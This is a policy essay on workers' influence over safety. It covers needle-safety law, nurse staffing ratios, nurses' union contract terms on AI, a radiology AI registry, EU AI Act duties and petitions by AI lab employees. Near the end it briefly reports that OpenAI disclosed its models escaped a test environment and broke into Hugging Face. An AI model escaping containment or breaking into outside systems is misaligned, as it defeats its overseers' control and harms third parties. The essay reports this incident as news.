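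In 1997 a nurse practitioner caught HIV and hepatitis C at a city clinic that had no safer needle devices. The *San Francisco Chronicle* investigated, and SEIU lobbied for a state law on needle safety with support from Kaiser Permanente, a large health insurer that runs its own hospitals. California's governor signed the law in September 1998.

By then SEIU was introducing bills in as many states as it could, because no federal agency wanted to take the lead. *Needlestick injuries* (Howler, 2000), an interview with one of the union's policy officials, explains how this put pressure on Washington. Device makers faced a different rule in each state and began to prefer a single federal one. Start-ups also wanted rules that would help them break into the market, while the big manufacturers said hospitals should decide for themselves. The American Hospital Association objected that regulation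 would cost too much and interfere with medical care.

Howler openly said that the campaign helped the union. The issue was an easy way to rally members, and candidates who wanted the union's money first had to state their position on needlesticks. But the union's interest matched the safety interest here, which is rarely so clear with crew sizes or staffing. A Republican Congress passed the law in October 2000, and President Clinton signed it on 6 November. By then, at least fourteen states had their own laws.

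### The duty to ask the people who use the device

The Act changed the rules of the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which regulates workplace safety. Employers whose staff might come into contact with blood must now:

- review each year what safer devices are on the market, and use those that are suitable and effective;
- ask for input from non-managerial staff who care for patients and could be injured, both in evaluating devices and in selecting them;
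- record in a written plan that they asked.

Most must also keep an injury log that records the brand of device and how each injury happened, without identifying the injured person.

OSHA's *Occupational Exposure to Bloodborne Pathogens; Needlestick and Other Sharps Injuries; Final Rule* (2001) lets employers decide how to ask workers for their views. A dentist with two hygienists can talk to them, while a large hospital probably needs something more formal. Employers do not have to ask everyone, and they may ask through a union. OSHA gave the example of San Francisco's public health network, where a committee of labour and management chose the preferred devices.

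OSHA (2008) explained in a letter that the employer makes the final choice of device but must take the staff's views into account. In an earlier letter, OSHA (2002) said that an employer cannot choose a device only because it is the cheapest, and that inspectors had already cited employers whose purchasing contracts left them without effective devices. The American Nurses Association wanted nurses to have more power. In *Don't Get Stuck with Unsafe Needles*, it advised that a committee should have the final say on devices, and that committee members should attend meetings in paid time while somebody else covers their patients.

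This is a direct precedent for giving operators a say in choosing AI systems. If a hospital wanted software to predict which patients were about to deteriorate, a similar law would require it to ask the nurses who would respond to the alerts, record what they said, and check every year whether something better was available. The duty also applies in workplaces without a union, and whether or not buying equipment counts as a working condition that employers must bargain over.

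The precedent has limits. OSHA exists to protect workers, and bad software would mostly harm patients, so another regulator would probably have to enforce the rule. Nurses also know when a needle has stuck them, but they may never learn that a program missed a dying patient.

### Injuries before and after the law

*Percutaneous Injuries before and after the Needlestick Safety and Prevention Act* (Phillips, Conaway and Jagger, 2012) examined 23,908 injuries at 85 hospitals between 1995 and 2005. The injury rate per employee had been rising slowly before the law. It fell by about 38 percent in 2001 and stayed well below the old level. The hospitals had volunteered their data, and the study had no comparison group of hospitals outside the law. Some hospitals had also started buying safer devices earlier. But the sudden fall came when the law took effect, as the market shifted sharply towards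 safer devices and OSHA issued more citations.

Operating theatres are close to a comparison group. *Increase in Sharps Injuries in Surgical Settings Versus Nonsurgical Settings* (Jagger, Berguer and colleagues, 2010) used data from the same network of hospitals.

| Injuries per 100 occupied beds | 1993–2000 | 2001–2006 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside surgery | 24.1 | 16.5 | −31.6% |
| In surgery | 6.3 | 6.8 | +6.5% |

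Surgical teams had barely adopted the safer devices, so the contrast suggests that the devices caused the fall elsewhere. It also shows how slowly safer tools can spread when the people choosing them are not the ones usually injured. Surgeons generally decide which instruments the team uses, but they suffered only 15.6 percent of the injuries. When a nurse or technician was hurt, someone else had usually used the instrument first. In 2005 the American College of Surgeons endorsed blunt needles for stitching certain tissues, yet by industry estimates fewer than 5 percent of the suture needles in use were blunt.

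None of this separates the effect of asking nurses from the effect of requiring safer devices, because the same law did both. In a 2006 survey, 95 percent of infection control directors thought frontline nurses could influence the choice of device, but only 43 percent of nurses agreed, according to Infection Control Today's *New study indicates needlestick injuries continue cause significant concern*. The survey was small, with 147 directors and 188 nurses, and Inviro Medical paid for it, according to Relias Media's *Study*. Inviro made safety syringes, so it had a reason to publicise discontent with existing ones, but that would not easily explain such a large gap between the two groups.

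OSHA enforcement is limited. Hospital Employee Health's *No 1 OSHA citation in hospitals bloodborne pathogens* reports that about 4 percent of hospitals had an OSHA inspection that led to a citation in the 2013 fiscal year, and that failing to involve frontline workers was among the most common faults. OSHA's *Bloodborne Pathogens and Needlestick Prevention* lists the requirement to ask staff for input as the eighth most cited part of the standard between October 2013 and August 2025.

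Progress has since stalled. The Massachusetts Department of Public Health (2025) found that injuries per hospital bed fell by about 2.5 percent a year from 2002 to 2009 and then stayed roughly flat until 2022. About half of the injuries in 2022 involved devices with a safety feature, so better training and designs might help. Nationally, injuries per employee have fallen somewhat since 2001, according to *Sharps injuries emotional statistical challenges*. International Safety Center's *EPINet Report for Needlestick and Sharp Object Injuries* (2025) gives 36.0 injuries per 100 occupied beds at 39 hospitals in 2024, which is higher than before the law, but that comparison is misleading because hospitals now treat far more people who do not stay overnight.

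The law accounts for little of the near disappearance of HIV infections at work. *Occupationally Acquired HIV Infection Among Health Care Workers* (Joyce, Kuhar and Brooks, 2015) reports 58 confirmed cases from 1985 to 2013, only one of them after 1999. The decline therefore began before the law took effect, and better treatment of patients and of injured staff probably explains much of it.

### California's limits on patients per nurse

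In 1999 California became the first state to require minimum nurse-to-patient ratios throughout its general hospitals. The California Nurses Association, a union, had sponsored the bill, which left the state health department to set the numbers. For medical and surgical wards, the nurses' union proposed three patients per nurse, SEIU four, and the hospitals' association ten. The state chose six, falling to five a year later. According to the California Nurses Association (2025), the process took three years of rulemaking and years of litigation, and the ratios came into force in January 2004.

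UNAC/UHCP's *California Nurse-to-Patient Ratios* sets out the state limits from 2008 beside those in the union's own contract with Kaiser.

| Ward | Most patients per nurse, state rule | Kaiser contract |
|---|---|---|
| Operating room | 1 | 1 |
| Intensive care | 2 | 2 |
| Labour and delivery | 2 | 2 |
| Step-down (between intensive care and an ordinary ward) | 3 | 3 |
| Emergency, most patients | 4 | 3 |
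| Children's ward | 4 | 3 |
| Medical and surgical | 5 | 4 |

The union had bargained for stricter limits than the state's on several wards, so the law gave nurses a minimum they could improve on. Under the state's rules, a nurse assigned to answer ambulance radio calls in an emergency department does not count towards the ratio, even if she helps with other work between calls (*R-37-01 regulation text*, 2003).

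Nurses help enforce California's staffing ratios. SEIU Local 121RN's *Did you know that California law sets nurse-to-patient ratio requirements for hospitals* (2018) tells members to file an "Assignment Despite Objection" form whenever they have too many patients. It warns that a nurse who does not file one has accepted the assignment and will struggle to prove the violation. These nurses are collecting evidence against their employer, whereas pilots file reports to NASA partly to protect themselves.

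Hospitals said they could not find enough nurses and would have to close beds. SEIU responded with a rally outside the hospital association's office and a plan to grade hospitals on their readiness, according to Infection Control Today's *Nurses Call on Hospital Industry to Protect Patients*. The association sued over the requirement to meet the ratios "at all times", which meant covering every break, and lost in 2004. That November, Governor Arnold Schwarzenegger issued an emergency order postponing the move from six patients per nurse to five until 2008. The California Nurses Association sued him and picketed his public appearances for months. A judge ruled against the order in March 2005, and Schwarzenegger dropped his appeal in November, after voters had rejected all four of his ballot measures.

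### Why few states followed

Twelve other states later passed weaker laws that required hospitals to set up staffing committees or disclose their staffing levels, according to *Nurse staffing and patient outcomes*. Unlike a fixed ratio, a committee can adapt when a ward's patients are unusually sick, and it costs a hospital much less. The California Nurses Association (2025) objected to leaving the decision to hospitals, arguing in a letter about psychiatric hospitals that hospitals often adjust their systems for estimating patients' needs to fit the budget. The 1999 law covered psychiatric hospitals too, but 25 years later the union was still asking the state to set their ratios.

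The hospital industry also argued that nobody had enough data to say what a safe minimum was. *Nurses' Working Conditions* largely supports this, finding "little empirical evidence" for any particular ratio. Nurses were divided over ratios. In 2018 about 70 percent of Massachusetts voters rejected ratios proposed by the state's main nurses' union. Hospitals had campaigned against the proposal, warning of high costs, and the state branch of the American Nurses Association sided with the hospitals. Oregon passed a law with ratios for most hospital wards in 2023, almost 25 years after California. The Australian states of Victoria and Queensland have ratios that are more flexible than California's, according to *A Delphi-based framework for optimizing nurse staffing in Chinese hospitals*.

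### Whether the ratios helped patients

Patients generally do better in hospitals with more nurses. The best-known early study, which *A longitudinal examination of the association between nurse staffing levels* summarises, covered 232,342 surgical patients at 168 American hospitals. Each extra patient per nurse was associated with 7 percent higher odds of dying within 30 days. A later review, *Are hospital nurse staffing practices associated with postoperative cardiac events and death*, found a significant link between staffing and deaths from complications after surgery in nine of 13 studies. Those nine findings are not fully independent, because Linda Aiken, a nursing researcher at the University of Pennsylvania, was an author of at least five of the studies.

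The most-quoted case for California's law is *Implications of the California Nurse Staffing Mandate for Other States* (2010), also by Aiken and colleagues. They surveyed 22,336 nurses in California, New Jersey and Pennsylvania in 2006 and matched their answers to hospital records. Nurses on medical and surgical wards in California had about two fewer patients each than those in the other two states. Surgical patients were less likely to die where workloads were lighter. The team calculated that with California's workloads, New Jersey would have had 13.9 percent fewer surgical deaths and Pennsylvania 10.6 percent fewer.

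Those figures are projections. The study looked at a single period, so it could not show whether deaths in California fell because of the law. Hospitals that employ more nurses may also have more money, better equipment and better surgeons, and statistical adjustments only partly account for these differences.

Studies that followed hospitals over time found less benefit to patients. Andrew Cook and colleagues (2012) compared Californian hospitals that had to improve their staffing with those that already met the standard. The law reduced the number of patients per nurse, but the hospitals it affected most did not improve more than the others on pressure sores or deaths from treatable complications. Barbara Mark and colleagues (2013) compared California with other states. Deaths from treatable complications fell more at some Californian hospitals than in the other states, but infections caused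 by medical care rose more at some, and there was no significant difference on two other measures.

These designs better isolate the law's effect, but they could still miss a real benefit because hospital billing records capture complications poorly and staffing was also improving elsewhere. Nationwide, registered nurses' hours per patient day on general wards rose by 22.9 percent between 2004 and 2011, according to *Nurse staffing and patient outcomes*.

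Better evidence for ratios comes from Queensland. Matthew McHugh, Aiken and colleagues (2021) followed 27 hospitals that had to meet new ratios and 28 that did not. The odds of death fell by 11 percent in the first group and did not change significantly in the second. The government chose which hospitals had to meet the ratios, so the study was not a randomised trial, but it measured the same hospitals before and after the change.

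*Nursing workload, nurse staffing methodologies and tools* argues that it would be very surprising if short staffing never hurt anyone, but that nobody has worked out how to identify the right staffing level. That seems fair, since the evidence supports having enough nurses more strongly than it supports California's specific ratios. The benefit to nurses may be easier to establish. Paul Leigh and colleagues (2015) estimated that California's law cut nurses' work injuries and illnesses by about a third compared with the trend in other states.

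### Whether patients do better in unionised hospitals

Michael Ash and Jean Ann Seago (2004) found that heart-attack deaths were 5.5 percent lower in Californian hospitals whose nurses had a union, after allowing for differences in patients and hospitals. Unions might improve care by raising pay, so that experienced nurses stay, or by making it safer to speak up. But nurses may find it easier to organise in hospitals that are already well run, which a comparison at a single point in time cannot rule out.

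*Nurse Unions and Patient Outcomes* (Arindrajit Dube, Ethan Kaplan and Owen Thompson, 2016) used a better method, comparing Californian hospitals where nurses voted for a union between 1996 and 2005 with hospitals where the union lost the vote. The unionised hospitals did better on 12 of 13 outcomes that nursing might affect, and the largest changes came in the year of unionisation. Hospitals where care was getting worse were more likely to hold a vote, which is the opposite of what the sceptical explanation predicts. Still, the hospitals where the union won may have differed from the others in ways that also affected patients, such as having a more united staff. An effect within a year is also surprisingly fast, since a first contract often takes more than a year to negotiate.

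Aaron Sojourner and colleagues (2015) found less favourable results in nursing homes. They compared homes where a union had narrowly won a vote with homes where it had narrowly lost, which makes the two groups very similar. Unionisation reduced staffing and had no detectable effect on the quality of care. Most nursing home workers are aides rather than registered nurses, so the result may not apply to hospitals, but it is a reason not to assume that every union of care workers will make patients safer.

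### Deaths during strikes

American nurses' unions must give a hospital ten days' notice of a strike, which allows it to move patients or hire replacements. In *Do Strikes Kill?*, Jonathan Gruber and Samuel Kleiner (2012) tested whether this is enough to protect patients, using New York State records from 1984 to 2004. They compared patients admitted to a hospital during a strike with patients admitted at other times, and used nearby hospitals without strikes to account for other changes.

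Patients admitted during a strike were 18.3 percent more likely to die in hospital and 5.7 percent more likely to be readmitted within 30 days of discharge. The economists estimated that this meant about 138 extra deaths among some 38,000 patients. The patients were about as ill as usual and received about as much treatment, so having sicker patients does not seem to explain the result. Patients who needed the most nursing fared worst, and hospitals that hired replacement nurses did no better than the others.

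This is fairly strong evidence that strikes harmed the patients who were in hospital at the time. A pilots' strike strands passengers because the planes stay on the ground, but a hospital still has patients to care for during a strike. The study cannot show whether a strike was worthwhile overall, because it did not follow what happened to later patients if the nurses won better staffing. These deaths also can't simply be subtracted from the benefits that Dube and colleagues found, which came from another state and used different measures.

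## Nurses, doctors and other professionals who work with AI

Nurses' unions won their rules on needles and staffing mainly from legislatures. On AI, they have so far won more through contracts with deployers (organisations, such as hospitals, that use an AI system in their own work). Between 2024 and 2026, American unions negotiated AI terms for tens of thousands of nurses, many of whom had gone on strike. Nurses therefore already act as a safety constituency, in that they have a programme and can penalise an employer that ignores it. They are much weaker at pooling information. If the same tool misleads nurses at fifty hospitals, no body like NASA collects their reports and looks for the pattern.

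### What nurses and doctors report

National Nurses United, the largest American union of registered nurses, surveyed more than 2,300 nurses and members between 18 January and 4 March 2024. According to Advisory Board (2024), a healthcare research firm, 60 percent did not trust their employers to put patient safety first when introducing AI. Half said their employers used software to calculate how sick each patient was and how much nursing they needed. Of those, 69 percent said the scores differed from their own assessments.

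About 12 percent worked with computer-generated hand-offs, the summaries that one nurse passes to the next at a change of shift. Fierce Healthcare's *National Nurses United pushes back against deployment of 'unproven' AI in healthcare* reports that almost half of that group said the summaries did not match their own view of the patient and left out important information. Healthcare Brew's *Nurses are setting rules about AI in their contracts* adds that 29 percent said they could not override the AI with their own judgement.

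The union surveyed its own members and used the results to demand "an immediate pause" on AI in healthcare, so the percentages may not hold for nurses in general. Nobody checked what happened to the patients either, so the survey doesn't show who was right when nurses disagreed with the scores. But the scores could plausibly be wrong, because they depend on nurses updating the records in real time, and a nurse with too many patients falls behind on her records when the ward most needs an accurate score.

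McKinsey's *Ushering in the next era of frontline nursing with AI* reports more positive views. The consultancy, which advises hospitals, surveyed more than 500 American nurses and found strong belief in AI's potential, with nearly 65 percent using more AI tools than a year before. The two surveys are compatible, since a nurse can like the technology and still distrust the people buying it. Doctors have mixed feelings too. In a 2024 American Medical Association survey of nearly 1,200 doctors, 88 percent wanted a designated channel for feedback on AI tools.

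### What nurses' contracts provide

The weakest contract term is notice, which only requires the employer to tell the union about new technology in advance. In 2025 a union at Kaleida Health in Buffalo, New York, asked for notice of "major" new technology and access to managers who understood it, according to 1199SEIU's *Technology, Artificial Intelligence, and Automation* (2025). Consultation goes further by requiring the employer to listen to the union before acting, but the employer still decides. An approval clause lets the union refuse the technology. An override clause applies once a tool is in use and lets a nurse overrule it if they think it is wrong.

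| Agreement | What nurses get | Kind of right |
|---|---|---|
| Mission Hospital, North Carolina, 2024 | No AI without the union's approval, by the union's account | Approval |
| South Shore University Hospital, New York, March 2025 | Review and recommendations before and during the introduction of AI | Consultation |
| University of California, November 2025 | A "central role" in selecting, designing and validating new technology | Consultation, possibly more |
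| Montefiore, New York City, February 2026 | A meeting if AI reduces staffing or undermines care; no compulsory AI that overrides reasonable clinical decisions | Consultation and override |
| Kaiser Permanente and the Alliance of Health Care Unions, ratified 2026 | A joint task force; notice of AI that monitors staff; human "ability to intervene, as appropriate" | Notice and consultation |

The South Shore clause was the first of its kind in New York State, according to *Strike Averted*, a statement by the New York State Nurses Association (NYSNA). The wording of the University of California contract, which covers 25,000 nurses until 2030, comes from a summary by the California Nurses Association. Mission Hospital is part of the HCA Healthcare chain. Nurses at 17 HCA hospitals in six states won a say in how the chain introduces AI, according to *Nurses secure AI protections from HCA* in Becker's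 Hospital Review.

A nurses' strike in New York City lasted 41 days in early 2026. Afterwards, the New York State Nurses Association (NYSNA) announced contracts for more than 20,000 nurses at 12 private hospitals, which included AI safeguards for the first time. Staffing, health benefits and violence at work were also in dispute, so the strike does not show how long nurses would stay out over AI alone.

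The Kaiser agreement is the best documented, because researchers from MIT and San Francisco State University sat in on the talks. *Negotiating to Work in Partnership on AI* (Kochan, Kelly and Minster, 2026) describes more than 150 hours of discussion about AI. The unions, which represent about 62,000 Kaiser workers, wanted a say from "inception", when somebody first decides which problem needs a tool. Managers replied that many purchasing decisions were confidential or needed specialist knowledge. One also warned that inception was hard to define, so putting the word in the contract could lead to frustration and grievances (formal complaints that an employer has broken the contract).

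The result was a task force of five union and five management members that shares plans and makes recommendations. The unions had demanded a right to override, but Kaiser Permanente and the Alliance of Health Care Unions' *AI and Technology* (2025) promises in its preamble that AI will "complement clinical judgment", with human evaluation and the ability to intervene "as appropriate". Kochan and colleagues praise the agreement as a landmark but concede that the preamble sets no clear, enforceable guardrails. Their concession is more credible because Kochan has studied the partnership between Kaiser and its unions since 1997 and is sympathetic to it.

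Kaiser nurses who advise patients by phone were less content, telling The Markup that monitoring and AI put speed and savings ahead of safety (*Kaiser nurses say surveillance of them is undermining healthcare*, 2026). Kaiser's Californian nurses picketed over staffing and AI on 1 September, according to *Kaiser nurses to picket across Bay Area over staffing, AI concerns* (Vinasco, 2026). Their contract talks were still going on a week later.

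Nurses at Munson Medical Center in Michigan ratified a newer agreement in June 2026. It defines AI and includes what their union calls "guardrails", according to Interlochen Public Radio (2026).

Munson Hospital had not yet bought any AI for nurses to use for notes or diagnoses, according to Interlochen Public Radio's *As nurses reach agreement with Munson Hospital* (2026). James Walker, who sat on the bargaining committee, worried about software that records a blood pressure reading when the cuff is not on properly. Maxim Topaz, a nursing professor at Columbia, says in the same article that managers frequently buy such technology and hand it down to nurses.

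Nurses at Allegheny General Hospital in Pittsburgh ratified a contract on 26 October, less than a month after voting to authorise a strike. *Pittsburgh nurses win AI guiderails as use of the technology soars* (Pittsburgh Post-Gazette, 2026) calls the contract's AI terms a first. Staffing was also a major issue in the talks, according to *AGH nurses celebrate after approving three-year contract with staffing, salary increases* (Goldstein, 2026).

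### Twelve jobs at Montefiore

The New York terms soon led to a dispute. On 28 May 2026 Montefiore, a hospital in the Bronx, told 12 nurses that their jobs would end on 12 July. The nurses did utilization review, which means reading patients' charts and making the case to insurers to pay for treatment. The hospital was giving the work to a contractor, Datavant.

When AI reduces staffing, the contract requires Montefiore to first meet the union to discuss how to avoid the effects. The union filed a grievance because the hospital had not done so. The hospital called the tool a "nonclinical program" for paperwork. Its executives say they do not know exactly which technology Datavant uses, according to The Rupture Brief's *Montefiore Nurses File a Second Grievance Over Jobs Sent to Datavant* (2026). If Datavant's work does not involve AI, the clause may not apply. In December the nurses filed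 a second grievance, suspecting that managers were doing work the contract reserves for union members.

A better clause would require the hospital to find out what AI its contractors use and tell the union. The override term doesn't help here either, since only a nurse who still has the job can use it. The socialist site WSWS (2026), a harsh critic of the union, had pointed out in February that the agreement let nurses follow their own judgement but did not stop AI from eliminating their jobs.

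The union's case is partly about safety. In NYSNA's *The Bronx Needs Real Nurses, Not AI!* (2026), nurses warn that software may drop complicated cases, and an insurer may then never approve a patient's surgery. That could happen, but the union gives no figures on how often nurses or software get such cases wrong. Marilyn Shuler, who had worked at Montefiore for 39 years, asked the hospital to stop the layoffs and keep a licensed nurse on the final review. The second request would be worth considering even if no jobs were at stake. The hospital could test it by comparing denied claims before and after the change.

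National Nurses United is more absolute, stating in *A.I.’s impact on nursing and health care* that the hands-on work of caring for people "cannot and should not ever be automated". Like the pilots' claim that no business case could justify a smaller crew, this statement leaves no room for contrary evidence.

### An alert that the nurse thinks is wrong

In *AI is making nurses second-guess their expertise*, Nogueira and Gleason imagine a nurse with 15 years' experience whose patient is recovering well from surgery. Subtle changes in his vital signs lead an algorithm to flag him as likely to get worse, but the nurse knows him and disagrees.

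If an alert for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, is only a message, a nurse can examine the patient and dismiss it. If the hospital has attached a protocol to the alert, such as blood tests and fluids within an hour, the nurse will usually need a doctor's agreement to do something else. Adam Hart, an emergency nurse in Nevada, told the Associated Press in 2025 about a patient whom a computer had flagged for sepsis. The protocol called for a large dose of fluids, but Hart realised that the patient was on dialysis and that so much fluid could be dangerous. The supervising nurse told him to follow the protocol anyway, but a doctor intervened and ordered a slower infusion.

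A clause like Montefiore's would have given Hart something to cite. But the hospital could reply that the order came from its protocol and a supervisor, and that the AI had only issued an alert. An override clause therefore needs to cover the protocols that an alert triggers.

Nurses can also be wrong to dismiss an alert. Gabriel Escobar and colleagues (2020) studied a system at Kaiser's hospitals in northern California that predicts which patients will deteriorate. Patients who set off an alert were about 16 percent less likely to die within 30 days where the system was in operation than similar patients where it was not. Specially trained nurses checked the alerts remotely before contacting the ward, so the result supports combining software with nurses more than using either alone.

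The hospital's software will probably log that the nurse dismissed the alert, perhaps with a reason from a short menu, and she may explain her decision in the patient's notes. She could also file an incident report, but hospital staff often don't report even serious harm, and here nobody was hurt. The Kaiser agreement doesn't require anyone to count these disagreements or send them to the developer. US medical device rules require hospitals to tell manufacturers about deaths and serious injuries, but not about a bad alert that a nurse caught in time. The developer may therefore see how often nurses dismiss its alerts without learning why.

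Researchers can fill some of this gap by measuring how often a system fails. Nurses had complained about sepsis alerts, and Andrew Wong and colleagues (2021) tested a widely used sepsis model from Epic, a maker of electronic health records, on 38,455 hospital stays in Michigan. The model missed 67 percent of the patients with sepsis, yet raised alerts in 18 percent of all stays. Epic disputed the study's method but later overhauled the model.

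### The radiologists' registry

The American College of Radiology, a professional body, routinely collects that kind of evidence through a registry called Assess-AI. Suppose software marks a head scan as showing a bleed, but the radiologist reports none. The registry compares the two results and records details such as the type of scanner and the patient's age. A hospital can then see whether agreement has dropped since it bought a new scanner, and how its results compare with those elsewhere.

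The registry also counts the scans on which software and radiologist agree, so it can measure how often they differ, which voluntary incident reports cannot. It works much like the flight recorders that supplement pilots' reports, and it doesn't require radiologists to admit mistakes. Setting it up took no bargaining or strikes.

When a radiologist and the software disagree, the radiologist may be the one who is wrong. Radiologists who see the software's answer before writing their report may also accept its errors, which the registry will then count as agreement. Hospitals join voluntarily, and neither they nor the developer has to act on a poor result.

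Nurses would find this approach harder to copy. A radiologist writes a definite finding for every scan, but a nurse's sense that a patient looks fine may never be recorded in a form that a computer can compare. A hospital could ask nurses to mark each alert as right or wrong and later check what happened to the patient. That would add work, so the unions would have good reason to bargain over the time it takes.

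### University teachers

Outside medicine, university teachers have also negotiated over AI. The American Association of University Professors' *Examples of Memoranda of Understanding* (2026) includes one that bans a university from using AI to reproduce a teacher's voice or likeness. It also provides for talks about using AI to replace teachers' professional judgement. Oregon State University agreed to a joint committee on how generative AI affects working conditions.

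Harvard University conceded less to its union. *Memo of Understanding on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records that the university rejected the union's proposed wording and may use AI "in its sole discretion", though the union can raise concerns in an existing committee. These texts mostly protect teachers' work rather than students' safety. A teacher may notice that a tutoring program gives distressed students bad advice, but a committee on working conditions is not an obvious place to report it.

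### What EU law gives workers

The European Union's AI Act puts duties on deployers whether or not their workers have a union. They apply to "high-risk" systems, which include many AI medical devices and software that employers use to monitor or evaluate staff. A hospital using such a system must:

- assign human oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it, and support them;
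- monitor the system, and if it appears to present a risk, stop using it and inform the provider and the authorities;
- tell workers' representatives and affected workers before using a high-risk system on them at work.

The developer must design the system so that the people overseeing it can disregard or reverse its output and are aware of the tendency to trust it too much. This requirement is stronger than Kaiser's "as appropriate". But the hospital chooses who oversees the system, and it could choose a doctor or a manager instead of the bedside nurse.

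The duty to inform workers gives them no right to be consulted or to refuse. It covers workers who are "subject to" a system, a phrase that fits software that times nurses' calls better than software that alerts them about a patient. National law can add protections. In Germany, an employer generally needs the agreement of the works council, a body elected by employees, before it introduces technology that can monitor their behaviour or performance.

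These duties were to start on 2 August 2026 for uses such as managing workers, and a year later for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In 2026 EU lawmakers agreed to postpone the first date to 2 December 2027 and the second to 2 August 2028. Hospitals' duties may change again, because the European Commission has also proposed leaving most AI requirements for medical devices to medical device law. For now, European nurses who want a say over an AI alert mostly depend on national law and their own agreements, as American nurses do.

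### How far a hospital's contract reaches

Nurses bargain with one hospital or chain at a time, so a good clause in North Carolina doesn't cover a nurse in Ohio. Even Kaiser stopped bargaining nationally with the Alliance in February 2026. According to Kaiser Permanente (2026), the AI terms had to go into separate local agreements, and members ratified 52 of them. Unions are trying to compensate by sharing contract wording. Penn State's *Learning Collaborative on Artificial Intelligence (AI) for Healthcare Unions and Union Leaders* collects clauses from healthcare contracts, and DAIR Institute's *Contract Language* points to a Berkeley inventory of technology terms from more than 175 agreements. Hollywood's screenwriters had an easier task in 2023 because the big studios bargain together, so a single strike could win AI terms from all of them.

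Shared wording does not help much when the fault is in a model that another company made. A hospital might buy note-taking software from a records company that relies on a general-purpose model from an AI lab. If the software invents a symptom, the nurse can complain to the hospital, the hospital to the records company, and the records company to the lab, but the nurse's contract binds only the hospital. Kochan and colleagues want Kaiser's task force to deal with vendors directly. Large buyers such as Kaiser could demand changes from their suppliers, but a small hospital has little leverage.

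Some staff also use AI tools that their employer has not approved, which Kochan and colleagues call "shadow use". These workers may know a good deal about how general-purpose models fail, but reporting those failures would mean admitting that they broke a rule. Airline reporting programmes have the same problem with deliberate workarounds.

Reliance on AI may also make professionals worse at noticing its mistakes. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find growths during colonoscopies. In colonoscopies performed without AI, the doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4 percent of examinations before the introduction and 22.4 percent afterwards. The study was not randomised, and other changes at the centres may have contributed to the drop.

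Nurses at Mission Hospital settled their contract during Hurricane Helene, when the hospital lost power for days and staff kept records on paper. Hannah Drummond, their chief representative, told Healthcare Brew that they would have been in serious trouble if they had depended on generative AI. Pilots' unions ask for training to maintain basic flying skills. The Kaiser agreement provides for training in new technology but not for practice working without it.

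## Petitions and union drives by employees of AI labs

A nurse's contract binds her hospital but not the lab whose model runs in the hospital's software. Employees of AI labs are much closer to decisions about the models, and since 2018 they have mostly tried to influence those decisions through petitions. Staff at Google DeepMind in London are also seeking recognition for a union, which would be the first at a leading AI lab.

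### From Project Maven to the Pentagon deals

In 2018 thousands of Google employees signed a petition against the company's contract for Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, and several resigned (Nolan, 2026, *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts*). Google promised not to develop AI for weapons, or for surveillance that broke international norms, and did not renew the contract in 2019.

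The protest got Google out of Maven but did not end the programme. Palantir, another technology contractor, took over the work, according to Lovely's *AI Worker Power is Near Its Peak*. The American military has reportedly used Maven for targeting in the Iran war, according to Computer Weekly. Google also became less tolerant of protest. In 2024 it fired 50 employees who had objected to a contract with the Israeli government, and in February 2025 it quietly removed the promise about weapons from its website.

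Early in 2026 Anthropic refused to sign a Pentagon deal without guarantees that the military would not use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous weapons. In February nearly 1,000 Google employees and over 100 OpenAI employees signed a letter, "We Will Not Be Divided", opposing those uses of their own companies' models. More than 600 Google employees later asked their chief executive to refuse classified work. Google and OpenAI both made deals with the Pentagon anyway, and Google's allows its models to be used for "any lawful purpose".

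Current and former Google employees blame layoffs and cost-cutting for their weaker position. The government had also made refusal much riskier for labs by labelling Anthropic a "supply chain risk" and ordering defence contractors to stop using the company's products. The prospect of the same treatment probably worried other labs more than a petition did.

### "Pacing the Frontier"

Labs were more receptive when employees asked for something the labs also wanted. On 28 July, staff from several labs published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which warned that the labs might be close to automating AI research, and that AI could then improve faster than people could understand or control it. Competition makes it hard for any company or country to slow down alone, so the staff asked the US government to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" for slowing down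 together, but they did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

A week earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The breach seems to have caused widespread alarm inside the labs, according to *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026).

More than 1,200 people had signed by the next day. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* includes Andrew Trask's count from the evening of publication.

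| Company | Signatories | Staff, from LinkedIn | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google (mainly DeepMind) | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

LinkedIn totals are rough and include salespeople and lawyers as well as researchers. The organisers seem to have focused on senior people, so the share of well-known researchers who signed was much higher. Employees of Meta signed too, but Mowshowitz noticed that SpaceX, which now owns the lab xAI, was conspicuously missing.

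The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, said his company had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. On 4 June, almost eight weeks before the petition, Anthropic had called for a global mechanism for pausing AI development.

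The petition is therefore weak evidence that employees can change their employers' minds. If a pilots' union and an airline's chief executive signed a joint statement on fatigue, the statement might do some good, but it would not show whether the union could win a dispute. The petition is better evidence of what people inside the labs believe, since staff at rival labs publicly agreed that they might need to slow down.

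The senior signatories in some ways resemble the anaesthetists who led their profession's safety campaign in the 1980s. But the anaesthetists could write their own standards, while the signatories are asking a government to act. John Schulman, chief scientist of the lab Thinking Machines, signed the petition but said he would like labs to start designing the mechanisms voluntarily, before the government gets involved.

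The wording also covers a wide range of opinion. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that "to survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race." His colleague Dean Ball said he did not know whether or when a slowdown would be necessary, but thought it negligent not to have a plan. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute called the petition's language "softpedaling". He argued that a phrase such as "emerging risks" lets the public think of hacking incidents when some signatories mean human extinction. Mowshowitz agrees that the ambiguity was deliberate but defends it as necessary to get so many signatures.

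He may be right about the signatures, but the ambiguity has a drawback. The pilots' union ALPA asked for a third person in the cockpit, a demand that a task force could test and reject. The signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* have not agreed on what should trigger a slowdown or how large it should be, so it would be hard to say whether a government had given them what they wanted.

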